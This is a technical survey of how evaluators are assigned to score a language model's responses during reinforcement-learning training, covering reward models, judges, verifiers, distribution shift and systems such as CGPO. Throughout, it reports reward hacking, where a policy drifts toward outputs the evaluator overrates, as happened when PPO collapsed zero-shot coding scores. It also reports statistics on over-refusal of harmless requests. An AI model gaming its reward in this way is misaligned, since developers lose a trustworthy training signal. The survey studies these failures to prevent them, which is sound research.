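# Routing Queries to Specialized Evaluators When the Query Distribution Shifts

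## What an evaluator router decides and what can shift

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on its own responses to prompts. An evaluator scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator can be a neural network, another language model or an ordinary program. Its accuracy depends on what it scores, so one that reliably picks the safer of two replies may be poor at checking algebra. An evaluator router is the rule or model that chooses which evaluator in a pool scores a given input.

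Most research on routing is about answer routers, which choose the model that answers a user's query. Answer routers and evaluator routers both read an input and pick from a pool, so findings about one are often suggestive for the other. But a bad pick by an answer router spoils only one reply, while a bad pick by an evaluator router puts a wrong score into training, which can change how the model answers many later prompts.

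Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs developers use to build a router and the inputs they later run it on. For an evaluator router, this shift has an unusual source, because the model in training generates part of the router's input and that model keeps changing.

### How scores train a model

The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Three kinds of evaluator can score its responses.

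A reward model is a network that gives each response a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard way to train one. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the score r so that the probability of a person preferring response w to response l for query x equals σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so their absolute level has no meaning.

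A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade a response or pick the better of two. It costs far less than human labelers but has its own biases. A verifier is a program that checks an output, for instance by running unit tests on code or matching a number against a known answer. Verifiers make few mistakes on the properties they can check, but those are limited and exclude qualities such as whether a condolence letter has the right tone.

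Policy-gradient training uses the score itself. Its goal is to maximize

average of r(x,y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and τ sets the price of moving. The policy samples responses, the evaluator scores them, and each update raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits the size of each update. The penalty exists because evaluators are imperfect. Without it the policy can drift toward odd responses that the evaluator overrates, a failure known as reward hacking.

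Online direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only an order. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, run it in batches of 16 prompts. The policy writes six responses to each prompt, the system forms four pairs from them, and an evaluator marks the better response in each of the 64 pairs. *WildReward* (2026) describes a leaner scheme, with eight fresh responses per prompt and a single pair made of the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring one. Either way the result is a set of labeled preference pairs, and for a pair with preferred response w and rejected response l the loss is

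L = −log σ( β · [ log π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) − log π(l|x)/π₀(l|x) ] )

Lowering L makes w more likely relative to l, measured against the frozen copy. The formula follows from the policy-gradient objective above. The policy that maximizes it is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ), so a response's score equals τ · log π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels that term, and substituting the difference into the reward model's formula gives the DPO loss, with β = τ.

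The evaluator affects this loss only by deciding which response is w. If it decides wrongly, the same formula trains the policy toward the worse response. Two reward models may score on different scales, so switching between them during policy-gradient training could distort the updates. Pairwise labels avoid this problem because a label means the same thing whichever evaluator produced it. Wu and Lu test their router only with DPO.

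### No evaluator leads in every domain

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 reward models and judges on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains the evaluator must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers and checks mainly whether the evaluator ranks all of them above the incorrect ones. Three of the leading evaluators scored as follows (in %):

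| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Wu and Lu take their motivating example from the first two columns. Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, beats LMUnit, a judge nine times its size, overall and on math and safety, but trails it on factuality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, has the lowest average of the three but beats Skywork on math by 12 points. A router that sent each domain's queries to the best of the three for that domain would average 88.1%, four points above Skywork alone.

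Two results make the case for routing less clear than the table suggests. LMUnit scores each response against a question, and the scores above come from runs that used a different question for each domain ("Is the response safe?" for safety). *LMUnit* (2024) also lists a run without the per-domain questions, in which factuality drops to 82.5%, below Skywork. LMUnit's lead on factuality therefore depends on already knowing that the prompt is about facts, which is what the router has to determine. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports a second 8-billion-parameter version, trained on more data, that scores 86.5% by itself, while perfect domain routing between the original Skywork model and LMUnit would reach about 86%. The gain from a router should always be compared with the gain from a better generalist, meaning one evaluator meant for all kinds of input.

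### What the router reads and how often it chooses

The simplest router reads only the prompt. LASeR, the earliest system Wu and Lu know of for choosing reward models during training, works this way. Their own router also reads both responses, because they reason that whether a reward model gets a comparison right depends on what the responses say and how they differ. Suppose a user asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller. If the two responses give different numbers, the router should pick an evaluator that is good at facts. If one response gives the number and the other refuses, it should pick one that is good at safety. A router that reads only the prompt can't distinguish these cases, because the prompt is the same in both.

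Designs also differ in how often they choose an evaluator. A developer can fix the evaluator for each declared task, as in a mixture of judges. LASeR chooses once per batch, so an algebra problem and a request for a poem share an evaluator if they are in the same batch. Choosing per prompt removes that constraint, and choosing per preference pair also lets two pairs from the same prompt go to different evaluators. Finer choices add little compute. The router has to encode each pair, for which Wu and Lu use a language model of 135 million parameters, but only one evaluator runs per pair, whereas a vote among all N evaluators would require N runs.

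Routers also differ in when they learn. An offline router trains on existing labeled comparisons and then stays fixed while the policy trains, so it starts out competent but may become outdated. An online router keeps updating during training, using signals from the policy's progress, so it can adapt but has little information at first.

### What to compare a router with

The weakest baseline is a random router, which scores close to the pool's average. A stronger one is the best single evaluator, the one with the highest average accuracy, used for every query. Beating that evaluator is more impressive if it was identified afterwards from the test results than if someone chose it in advance. Of the four reward models in Wu and Lu's pool, one produced the best policy on four of five benchmarks, but a different one did so on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A developer who had to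 choose one beforehand could easily have missed the best model for GSM8K or for the other four.

The upper bound on accuracy is set by the oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks a correct evaluator if the pool has one. Wu and Lu took pairs from RewardBench 2 and dropped every pair that all four reward models misjudged, so the oracle scores 100% on the remaining 2,939 pairs. On the same pairs, the random router scores 84.5% and the best single evaluator, chosen in hindsight, scores 87.7%.

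The 12-point gap between the best single evaluator and the oracle overstates what any real router could gain. If four evaluators each judged a pair by an independent coin flip, at least one would be correct 15 times out of 16, and the oracle would be scored as correct each time. Some of the disagreement between real evaluators is similar noise, which no feature of the input predicts.

### Four kinds of shift

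The mildest shift is a change in the mix of domains that the router already handles. In the scores above, Skywork is 5.4 points better than LMUnit on safety, and LMUnit is 2.6 points better on factuality. If a stream contains only safety and factuality prompts, Skywork is therefore the better single choice until factuality prompts exceed about two thirds of the stream, and LMUnit is better after that. A router that recognizes both domains well should lose little accuracy when the mix changes. If it recognizes safety prompts better than factuality ones, its average accuracy will fall as the share of factuality prompts grows, even though it treats each prompt as before.

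A new domain is harder to handle. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one specialist judge each for math, code and safety. A request for a short story fits none of these domains, but a router choosing among these judges must still pick one, even though none of them may be suitable.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives an error bound that makes the difference between these two cases precise for a single reward model without a router. If L is the model's mean squared error on its training data, its average error on the policy's responses is at most C·√L, where C is no larger than the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. The prompt factor is the root mean square, over the training prompts, of the ratio of each prompt's new frequency to its frequency in training.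 If the training data were 90% chat and 10% math and the mix in use is 60% and 40%, the factor is √(0.6²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1) = √2, so the worst-case error is 41% higher than with no change in prompts. If the training data contained no math, the ratio would involve a division by zero and the bound would not limit the error. The bound gives only a maximum, and the actual error may be lower, but it shows why a new domain differs in kind from a reshuffled mix.

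The response factor in the same bound grows as the policy departs from the models that wrote the training responses. This third shift happens even if the prompts never change. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a policy in training gradually produces responses unlike the reward model's training data, which can leave the scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. The shift does not always cause these problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge's scores against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote during training. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate its reward.

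An offline router that reads only prompts will choose the same evaluator for a given prompt at the first step and the last, however much the responses shift. A router that reads the responses can react to the shift, but its inputs then drift away from the data it was trained on.

Finally, the pool can change while the inputs stay the same, because developers add, retire and retrain evaluators. *VERA* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge whose accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell from 81.4% to 50.4% after a round of adaptation to other data, while its scores in the other five domains were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. A router that had learned to send safety queries to this judge would keep doing so. Adding an evaluator causes a different problem, since a router such as Wu and Lu's learns a separate set of numbers for each reward model and has none for a new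 one. Some answer routers handle additions better. The one in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) predicts how well each model would score on a prompt and extends easily to new models.

### When routing beats a single generalist

How many mistakes can a router afford? Suppose every specialist judges inputs from its own domain with accuracy a and inputs from other domains with a lower accuracy b. A generalist has accuracy g everywhere. The router sends a share e of inputs to the wrong specialist. Then

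routed accuracy = (1 − e)·a + e·b = a − e·(a − b)

and this exceeds g exactly when

e < (a − g) / (a − b)

The numerator is the specialist's gain over the generalist when the router is right, and the denominator is the loss from misrouting an input. With a = 0.92, b = 0.65 and g = 0.85, the threshold is 0.07/0.27, or about 26%. A router that misroutes 10% of inputs reaches 89.3%, which beats the generalist's 85%. At 35% it falls to 82.6%, and the developer would do better without a router. If the generalist is at least as good as the specialists on the inputs they specialize in, the threshold is zero or negative and routing can't beat the generalist.

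Measured values can be much less forgiving than these. Su and colleagues report accuracies for specialists, for a judge trained on math alone, and for two generalists trained on all three domains: one by reinforcement learning on the mixed data, the other by distillation, in which it learned from the specialists' token probabilities. Treating the math-only judge as the wrong specialist gives these thresholds:

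| Domain and generalist | Specialist (a) | Math-only judge (b) | Generalist (g) | Break-even misrouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, mixed training | 76.4% | 56.3% | 75.2% | 6% |
| Safety, distilled | 76.4% | 56.3% | 78.6% | none |
| Code, mixed training | 74.1% | 68.6% | 71.8% | 42% |
| Code, distilled | 74.1% | 68.6% | 73.9% | 4% |

On code, a router could send two in five inputs to the math judge and still match the mixed-training generalist, because the math judge is not bad at code. On safety, it could misroute only one input in sixteen and still match the same generalist. To match the distilled generalist on code, the router could misroute almost no inputs, and on safety the distilled generalist beats the specialist. These judges have 7 billion parameters, and results may differ for larger ones, but they suggest that the quality of the available generalist matters as much as the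 quality of the router.

The formula simplifies in several ways. Real pools have a different accuracy for every combination of evaluator and domain, and overall accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. Many inputs also belong to more than one domain. Su and colleagues assign their specialists by dataset label and concede that a single expert may miss secondary criteria on such prompts. The formula also assumes that misrouted inputs are typical, but they are more likely to be borderline. For example, the math judge may be almost as accurate as the coding judge on a coding question that looks like math.

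The rate e also differs from the rate of strict routing errors, where the chosen evaluator is wrong and another in the pool would have been right. With b = 0.65, the wrong specialist still judges 65% of misrouted inputs correctly.

All four quantities can change. A different mix of queries changes the average e. No specialist matches a new domain, so routing there can only achieve b, not a. As the policy learns, all four can change at once. Retraining an evaluator can lower a without changing e. After the safety collapse in *VERA*, for example, even flawless routing to that judge would do worse than any generalist above 50.4%. The size of the effect on real routers has to be measured, but Wu and Lu found that their offline router's lead over the best single reward model, chosen in hindsight, shrank on unfamiliar pairs.

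The last simplification is to treat accuracy as the goal. Developers want a better policy, and a more accurate evaluator doesn't always produce one. Malik and colleagues trained policies by PPO with 17 different reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced similarly good results. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often failed to improve it, even when they had top scores. A router can therefore be several points above the break-even line without improving the trained model.

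## Assigning evaluators by declared task

The simplest evaluator router is a lookup table. Developers choose the training prompts, usually one dataset at a time, so they know which prompts are algebra problems and which are small talk. They can assign an evaluator to each dataset before training starts, without using a model to infer each prompt's domain from its wording.

There is a strong case for assigning evaluators this way. A verifier usually needs something besides the prompt and the response, such as a reference answer or a set of unit tests. A developer who stores that material with the prompt has in effect already chosen the evaluator, and a learned router could at best reproduce that choice. Using the table takes almost no compute, and anyone can audit it by reading it. Because the table ignores the responses, changes in the policy don't affect which evaluator it assigns. A label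 can also hold information that isn't in the text. A careless classifier might label "How to kill the lights" violent, but a developer who took it from a collection of harmless questions knows it is harmless.

But the argument holds only if the labels are right, each prompt belongs to one class, and the developer has thought of every kind of task that matters.

### Constrained Generative Policy Optimization

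Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, set out a detailed version of this design at Meta, called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). The models are now old, but the paper spells out every step:

1. Developers sort the prompts into classes that don't overlap. They can do this while collecting the data, or give a language model definitions of the classes and have it do the sorting.
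2. Each class gets one reward model, a set of pass-or-fail checks and its own training settings. Several classes may share a reward model.
3. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch from the class.
4. Every check for that class runs on every response. A response that fails any of them counts as a violation.
5. The reward model scores each response relative to a baseline response to the same prompt. Violations get zero instead.
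6. The training program computes a gradient for each class, multiplies it by a weight that the developers chose, and adds up the results to update the policy.

Xu and colleagues call the checks in step 4 a "mixture of judges", but the ones that match a final answer, run unit tests or count paragraphs are verifiers.

The score in step 5 is the calibrated reward. For prompt s, response a and baseline response ā, it is

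R(s,a) = σ( r(s,a) − r(s,ā) )

This has the same form as the formula used to train reward models, so it estimates the probability that a person would prefer the response to the baseline. The baseline can come from existing training data, or the starting policy can write it before training begins.

The calibrated reward partly solves the problem of reward models scoring on different scales. Subtracting the baseline's score cancels any tendency of a reward model to score everything high on a given prompt, and σ keeps any single extreme score from dominating an update. But the calibrated reward doesn't correct for differences in confidence between reward models. If one gives a score difference of 4 and another gives 0.4 for the same gap in quality, the first model's rewards will be near 0 and 1 while the second's stay near 0.5, so the first model's class will contribute more to the summed gradient.

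CRPG, the policy-gradient version of CGPO, then adjusts the reward in two steps. First, it shrinks the reward toward zero as the policy's probability for the response rises above the starting policy's, with the reward reaching zero at a limit set for the class. Then it subtracts the average reward of the batch, so a violating response with a reward of zero usually ends up with a negative value, and the update makes that response less likely.

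An example from the paper's appendix shows how the checks can correct the reward model. The task is to simplify 9 · (12/7) · (−35/36), which equals −15. One response drops the minus sign and answers 15, yet the reward model scores it 4.75 and a correct response 4.59. If the baseline also scored 4.59, the calibrated rewards would be σ(0.16) = 0.54 for the wrong answer and 0.50 for the right one, and in a batch of just these two the update would slightly favor the wrong answer (+0.02 against −0.02). The math check compares each answer with the stored one and sets the wrong response's reward to zero. The average reward then drops to 0.25, and the update favors the right answer (+0.25 against −0.25).

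A coding example in the same appendix supports the point more strongly than Xu and colleagues intended. The task is to test whether a number is a perfect cube. The reward model scores a response with a long, faulty list of cubes at 1.8 and a response that uses a formula at 0.96, although the paper marks the second as the high-quality response. But the formula takes the integer square root where it needs the cube root, so it wrongly rejects 27, and unit tests would have failed both responses.

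Xu and colleagues tested two other ways of using the same checks and reward models. CRRAFT keeps the highest-scoring response that passed every check and trains the policy to imitate it. CODPO builds a preference pair from the highest-scoring response that passed and the lowest-scoring one that failed, then trains the policy on that pair with a DPO loss.

### Five tasks and three reward models

The experiment used five classes:

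| Task | Prompts | Reward model | Checks used for this task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | UltraChat, LMSys-55k, XSTest, TriviaQA, ARC | Helpfulness | Factuality (TriviaQA and ARC only) |
| Instruction following | Synthetic prompts with format rules | Helpfulness | Compliance with the stated rules |
| Math and coding | MATH, GSM8K, Aqua, APPS | Helpfulness | Final answer or unit tests |
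| Engagement | LMSys-1M | Engagement | None |
| Harmful intent | Prompts from the safety reward model's training data | Safety | Safety policy |

Two further checks each serve two tasks. The first looks for false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, in general chat and one other task. The second concerns style, but Xu and colleagues don't describe it.

There is less routing here than the five rows suggest, since three of the tasks share the helpfulness reward model. They share it because Xu and colleagues expected one model trained on mixed data to do better than three separate ones. For those three tasks, only the checks are specialized.

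The classes are also just lists of datasets. LMSys-55k and LMSys-1M both contain prompts that people typed to chatbots, yet the first goes to the helpfulness reward model and the second to the engagement reward model, which estimates whether a user would click "like". So although no prompt belongs to two classes, two nearly identical questions can get different evaluators because they come from different datasets. That may be harmless, or even intended, if the developers want to use some chat prompts to train each quality. But it means the label reflects what the developers want to optimize on a prompt, which isn't always what the prompt is about.

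Within general chat, the factuality judge runs only on the two datasets that come with stored answers. The other chat prompts get no factuality check.

The false-refusal judge depends on the class label more than any other check does. It is a small language model that reads only the response and classifies it as a refusal or not. Because the judge doesn't receive the prompt, the label has to determine whether a refusal was justified. If a request for bomb-making instructions were labeled as general chat, the judge would mark every refusal as a violation, and a response that gave the instructions could earn a positive reward. For a pair with one refusal and one harmful answer, this labeling error would bring the evaluator's accuracy close to zero, far below the 65% assumed for a wrong specialist in the break-even example.

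### What the Llama experiment found

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.0 70B on example responses, then ran 3,000 steps of DPO as a warm-up. From that model they trained the three CGPO variants and a PPO baseline for 600 steps each, with 1,024 samples per step. A second baseline continued DPO to 14,000 steps. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems that a model can attempt with no worked examples (zero-shot) or with four in the prompt.

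| Test | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.006 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| MBPP, zero-shot | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
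| Safety violations (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| False refusals (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The PPO model solved only one of HumanEval's 164 problems zero-shot, a score of 0.006, while CRPG solved about 125. The PPO model could still code, though. With four examples in the prompt it scored 0.66, against 0.71 for CRPG, and the two were level on MBPP. PPO most likely changed how the model presents an answer when the prompt doesn't show the expected form. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they don't show what the PPO model wrote in place of working code.

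The warm-up column supports this reading. Before any PPO or CGPO training, the model scored only 0.15 zero-shot but 0.70 with examples. Much of CRPG's gain on HumanEval therefore came from getting the model to do without examples what it could already do with them, which is useful because users seldom supply examples. Plain DPO also closed most of the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with examples, reaching 0.59 without any checks.

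On math, the gains over PPO were small, two points on both MATH and GSM8K. On safety, CRPG cut false refusals from PPO's 12% to 4%, the lowest rate of any method, but its responses broke the safety rules 5% of the time, the highest rate. CODPO had 1% violations and 24% false refusals. All three variants used the same classes, reward models and checks, so the balance between the two kinds of error depends at least as much on the optimizer as on the assignment of evaluators.

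### Was it the checks or the task labels?

The comparison with PPO can't show that assigning evaluators by task helps. The PPO baseline used a single reward model, trained on all the preference data merged, and applied it to every prompt with no checks. CGPO used separate reward models, added the checks, calibrated the rewards and gave each class its own settings, such as more responses per prompt for math than for chat. Any of these changes could explain the difference in results.

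One further experiment helps separate the effect of the checks from that of the task-specific reward models. Xu and colleagues reran CRPG without the checks and kept everything else the same. Zero-shot coding scores rose at first, then fell sharply after about step 180, much as they had under PPO. The model still improved on math and on coding with examples, but by less than with the checks.

Giving each task its own reward model didn't prevent the collapse, but adding the checks did. This is good evidence for running unit tests on code. It is weaker evidence for routing, because chat prompts have no unit tests to run. The missing experiment would keep the checks wherever a prompt has an answer or tests, but use the single merged reward model for every prompt. If that run matched CGPO, the split into three reward models would be unnecessary.

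In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test, on models that answer questions about images. They collected 600,000 training examples from 59 datasets and assigned each dataset by hand to one of six categories, according to the main skill it exercises. Ten reward functions cover the different types of answer. The functions include exact matching, a measure of overlap for boxes drawn around objects, and a judge for open-ended responses. Sarch and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with these routed rewards and once with a standard math verifier for everything.

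| Category | Before training | Math verifier only | Routed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images | 57.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Science and math | 41.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| Spatial reasoning and action | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 49.4 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Locating, counting and searching | 50.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Captions and instruction following | 64.8 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
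| All 30 benchmarks | 52.4 | 51.8 | 57.2 |

Training with the math verifier alone left the model slightly worse overall than no training, whereas routing produced a gain of almost five points. Captions and instruction following make up only three of the 30 benchmarks but account for about two thirds of the difference between the two runs. In the first three categories, where most answers are numbers, letters or short phrases, routing added less than a point. This pattern makes sense because a math verifier can check an answer like "126" but not a caption. It also means the baseline was easy to beat. *Vero* doesn't compare routing with a single capable judge for all six categories, which would have been a harder test.

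In the same project, Sarch and colleagues tried leaving captions and instruction following out of the training data while using an answer format from earlier work. The model's score on those tasks fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it began to answer everything tersely. Better formatting instructions raised the score to 47.7, but it exceeded 64.8 only when the missing category was added, with a judge to score it. The rewards in the other five categories may all have been correct, since a lookup table can send every training prompt to the right evaluator and still leave the policy worse at tasks that nobody declared.

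### Prompts that fit two classes

Xu and colleagues don't measure how often a prompt is assigned to the wrong class. Their appendices describe the datasets, the wording of the checks and several examples of reward hacking, but contain no audit of the labels. If the label comes from the dataset and the dataset is a collection of competition math, the error rate is probably tiny. If a language model sorts the prompts, which they offer as an alternative, the lookup table becomes a classifier and will misclassify some prompts.

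Some prompts have no single right class. Suppose a parent asks:

"My daughter weighs 18 kg. The dose is 15 mg per kg and the syrup has 120 mg in 5 ml. How much do I give her, and can she also have a cold remedy with the same painkiller in it?"

The dose is 18 × 15 = 270 mg, which is 11.25 ml of syrup. The answer to the second half is that the remedy counts toward the same limit, so giving both risks an overdose. Here are four possible responses and what CGPO's checks would do with them, assuming that the math class stores 11.25 as the answer and the chat class stores nothing:

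| Response | Filed under math | Filed under general chat |
|---|---|---|
| 11.25 ml, and the cold remedy is fine | Passes | Passes |
| 9 ml, and warns against the cold remedy | Zero reward | Passes |
| 11.25 ml, and warns against the cold remedy | Passes | Passes |
| Declines and suggests a pharmacist | Zero reward | Zero reward |

If the query is declared as math, the dangerous first response passes because its number is right. If it is declared as general chat, the arithmetic goes unchecked as well. In both cases, only the helpfulness reward model is left to distinguish the first response from the third, but reward models often fail to tell true claims from false ones, which is why Xu and colleagues added a factuality judge.

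The obvious fix is to attach checks to requirements instead of classes. The prompt would carry one tag for the calculation and one for the medical advice, each with its own check and stored reference. CGPO's rule that a response must pass every check already allows this, but it rejects more good responses as checks are added. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good responses and the mistakes are independent, four checks reject about 19% of them. CGPO's math check makes such mistakes, since it fails correct answers that aren't in the required format. Xu and colleagues accept this because it also teaches the model to follow the format.

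Reward models are harder to combine than checks. A prompt with two tags might require two reward models, and someone then has to decide how much weight each one gets. CGPO uses separate classes to avoid that decision. Xu and colleagues give the example of a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, which may work well on safe prompts but produce risky answers on dangerous ones. Answering the dosing question requires some such weighting, even if the prompt is assigned to a single class.

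### How current models assign rewards

Recent model reports show that assigning evaluators by declared task is common, though they attach the declaration to different things. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) attaches it to the training environment, a software package that contains the prompts, any reference answers or tests, and the reward functions. Choosing a prompt therefore determines its evaluator, so there is no separate routing step.

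NVIDIA's Nemotron models moved toward the same arrangement over several months. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first on verifiable rewards across many environments and later, in a separate stage, on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts math, code, safety, chat and about a dozen other areas into one stage of training on verifiable rewards. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined verifiable rewards and human preferences in a single stage that sends samples from each environment to the matching verifier or reward model. One reason to mix environments, according to *Nemotron 3 Super*, is that each update then reflects all of them, which helps keep the model from getting worse at one task while it learns another.

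*GLM-5* (2026) assigns evaluators more finely. Its reasoning stage covers math, science, code and problems that require tools, and uses "domain and source-specific judge models or evaluation systems". Two math problems from different collections can thus get different evaluators, which seems sensible, since collections differ in how they write answers. For general conversation, GLM-5 combines rules, trained reward models and language-model judges instead of picking one, on the grounds that rules cover little, reward models are easier to exploit, and judges give noisier scores.

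Other systems choose an evaluator based on whether a response can be checked. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by written rubrics. *VeriGraph* (2026), on agents that analyze data, uses one judge prompt to compare findings with a reference answer and another to score relevance, depth and logic on open-ended research questions that have no reference answer. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching for fixed answers, execution for code, and reward models trained for each domain where a correct answer can take many forms.

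Mixing evaluators again raises the problem of differing scales, and the solutions are often simple. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond. A judge gives five ratings from 1 to 5, and the reward is their mean times five. Some examples also have verifier code that returns 0 or 1, which is multiplied by 25 to give both rewards the same maximum. The minimums still differ, since the lowest valid ratings from the judge earn 5 and a failed verifier check earns 0.

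*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a variation that also handles prompts that fit no specialist. In a later training stage, several specialist teachers train one student model. Each teacher acts as an evaluator by scoring every token the student writes according to the probability the teacher assigns it. Each prompt goes to the teacher trained on its environment. Prompts from other environments go to a frozen copy of the student, which gives no signal while the student still matches it and pulls the student back if it drifts. For an unfamiliar domain, this is safer than picking the nearest specialist. Some skills peaked within a few steps and then declined, so in the second half of the stage the developers retired the agent and reasoning teachers and sent those prompts to a frozen copy as well.

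The reports disclose much less about assignment mistakes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes merging more than ten teachers and sorting the training samples by teacher index, but that passage doesn't explain how a sample gets its index. None of the reports' accounts of reward assignment gives the share of prompts with an unsuitable evaluator or a rule for prompts that belong to two domains. *GLM-5* mentions stable gains in all four of its reasoning domains, which suggests that the labels are mostly right, but it doesn't compare the labels with any other assignment.

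For math and code, this silence probably matters little, because a misfiled prompt would lack the answer or tests its verifier needs, and someone would notice. For chat, however, a reward model or judge will score any text, so a misfiled prompt produces no error message. Chat prompts from real users also come without labels, so a developer who wants to train on them has to infer the right evaluator from the text, which is what a learned router does.

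## Learning which evaluator to trust on each input

Learning which evaluator to choose helps when task labels are missing, and also when they are correct but too coarse, because an evaluator's accuracy varies within a task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, had ten language-model judges grade groundedness, meaning how well the source documents support an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as stronger judges on short answers but fell well behind them on long ones. Long answers more often contained a few unsupported claims, and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to give full marks to answers with such claims. A lookup table with one entry for groundedness can't account for this, because answer length varies within the task.

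LLM Jury-on-Demand predicts how reliable each judge will be on each input. For every judge, a set of decision trees uses features such as word counts, readability and topic to estimate the probability that the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. The judges with the highest estimates then score the answer, and the system averages their scores, weighted by the estimates. On groundedness, these averages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A plain average of all ten judges reached 0.58, the best single judge 0.63 and a fixed weighting of the ten 0.65. Fixed weights could therefore supply 0.07 of the 0.10 gain over the plain average, and choosing judges per input added the other 0.03.

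Training one generalist judge avoids the need to choose an evaluator for each input, but Su and colleagues describe a "seesaw effect", in which adding domains to a judge's reinforcement learning weakens abilities it already had. Their distilled generalist did not show this effect, so the argument for routing based on it is strongest where developers have no good way to merge specialists.

### Two designs from 2024

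Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, trained small reward models on five preference datasets and compared three ways to route inputs. MoRE uses a gate inside a single model to send each input through two of several expert layers. RODOS has a separate reward model for each dataset and a router that picks one based on the prompt. ARLISS also has five specialists and a router, but it stores each specialist as an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and swaps the adapters on one shared model.

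| Design | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One large model | 435 million | 69.7% |
| One smaller model | 185 million | 69.5% |
| MoRE | 207 million | 69.6% |
| RODOS | 1,110 million | 70.0% |
| ARLISS | 197 million | 69.8% |

Namgoong and colleagues treat differences below two points as ties, so all five designs tie on average. A router also could not improve results on two of the datasets, because every model scored about 50% on HellaSwag, no better than guessing, and over 99% on Dahoas.

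The clearer benefit of RODOS was easier maintenance. To add a domain, a developer trains one small reward model and retrains the router. For the smallest dataset, this takes 235 plus 2,426 seconds per pass through the data, against 17,392 seconds to train the large model on everything. But the router learns to recognize a prompt's domain rather than predict which reward model will be right, so it would send a HellaSwag prompt to the HellaSwag specialist even though that specialist's accuracy is near chance.

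Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a gate on preferences instead of domain labels. Their reward model, ArmoRM, gives each response 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The gate reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none negative, that sum to 1. The reward is

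R(x,y) = g₁(x)·r₁(x,y) + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉(x,y)

A prompt that invites dangerous answers should put a large weight on safety, while a math problem should put little there.

Most of the 19 scores favored long responses. Wang and colleagues correct this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. They choose each multiple so that the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. The multiples then stay fixed, so the bias toward length can return on other data.

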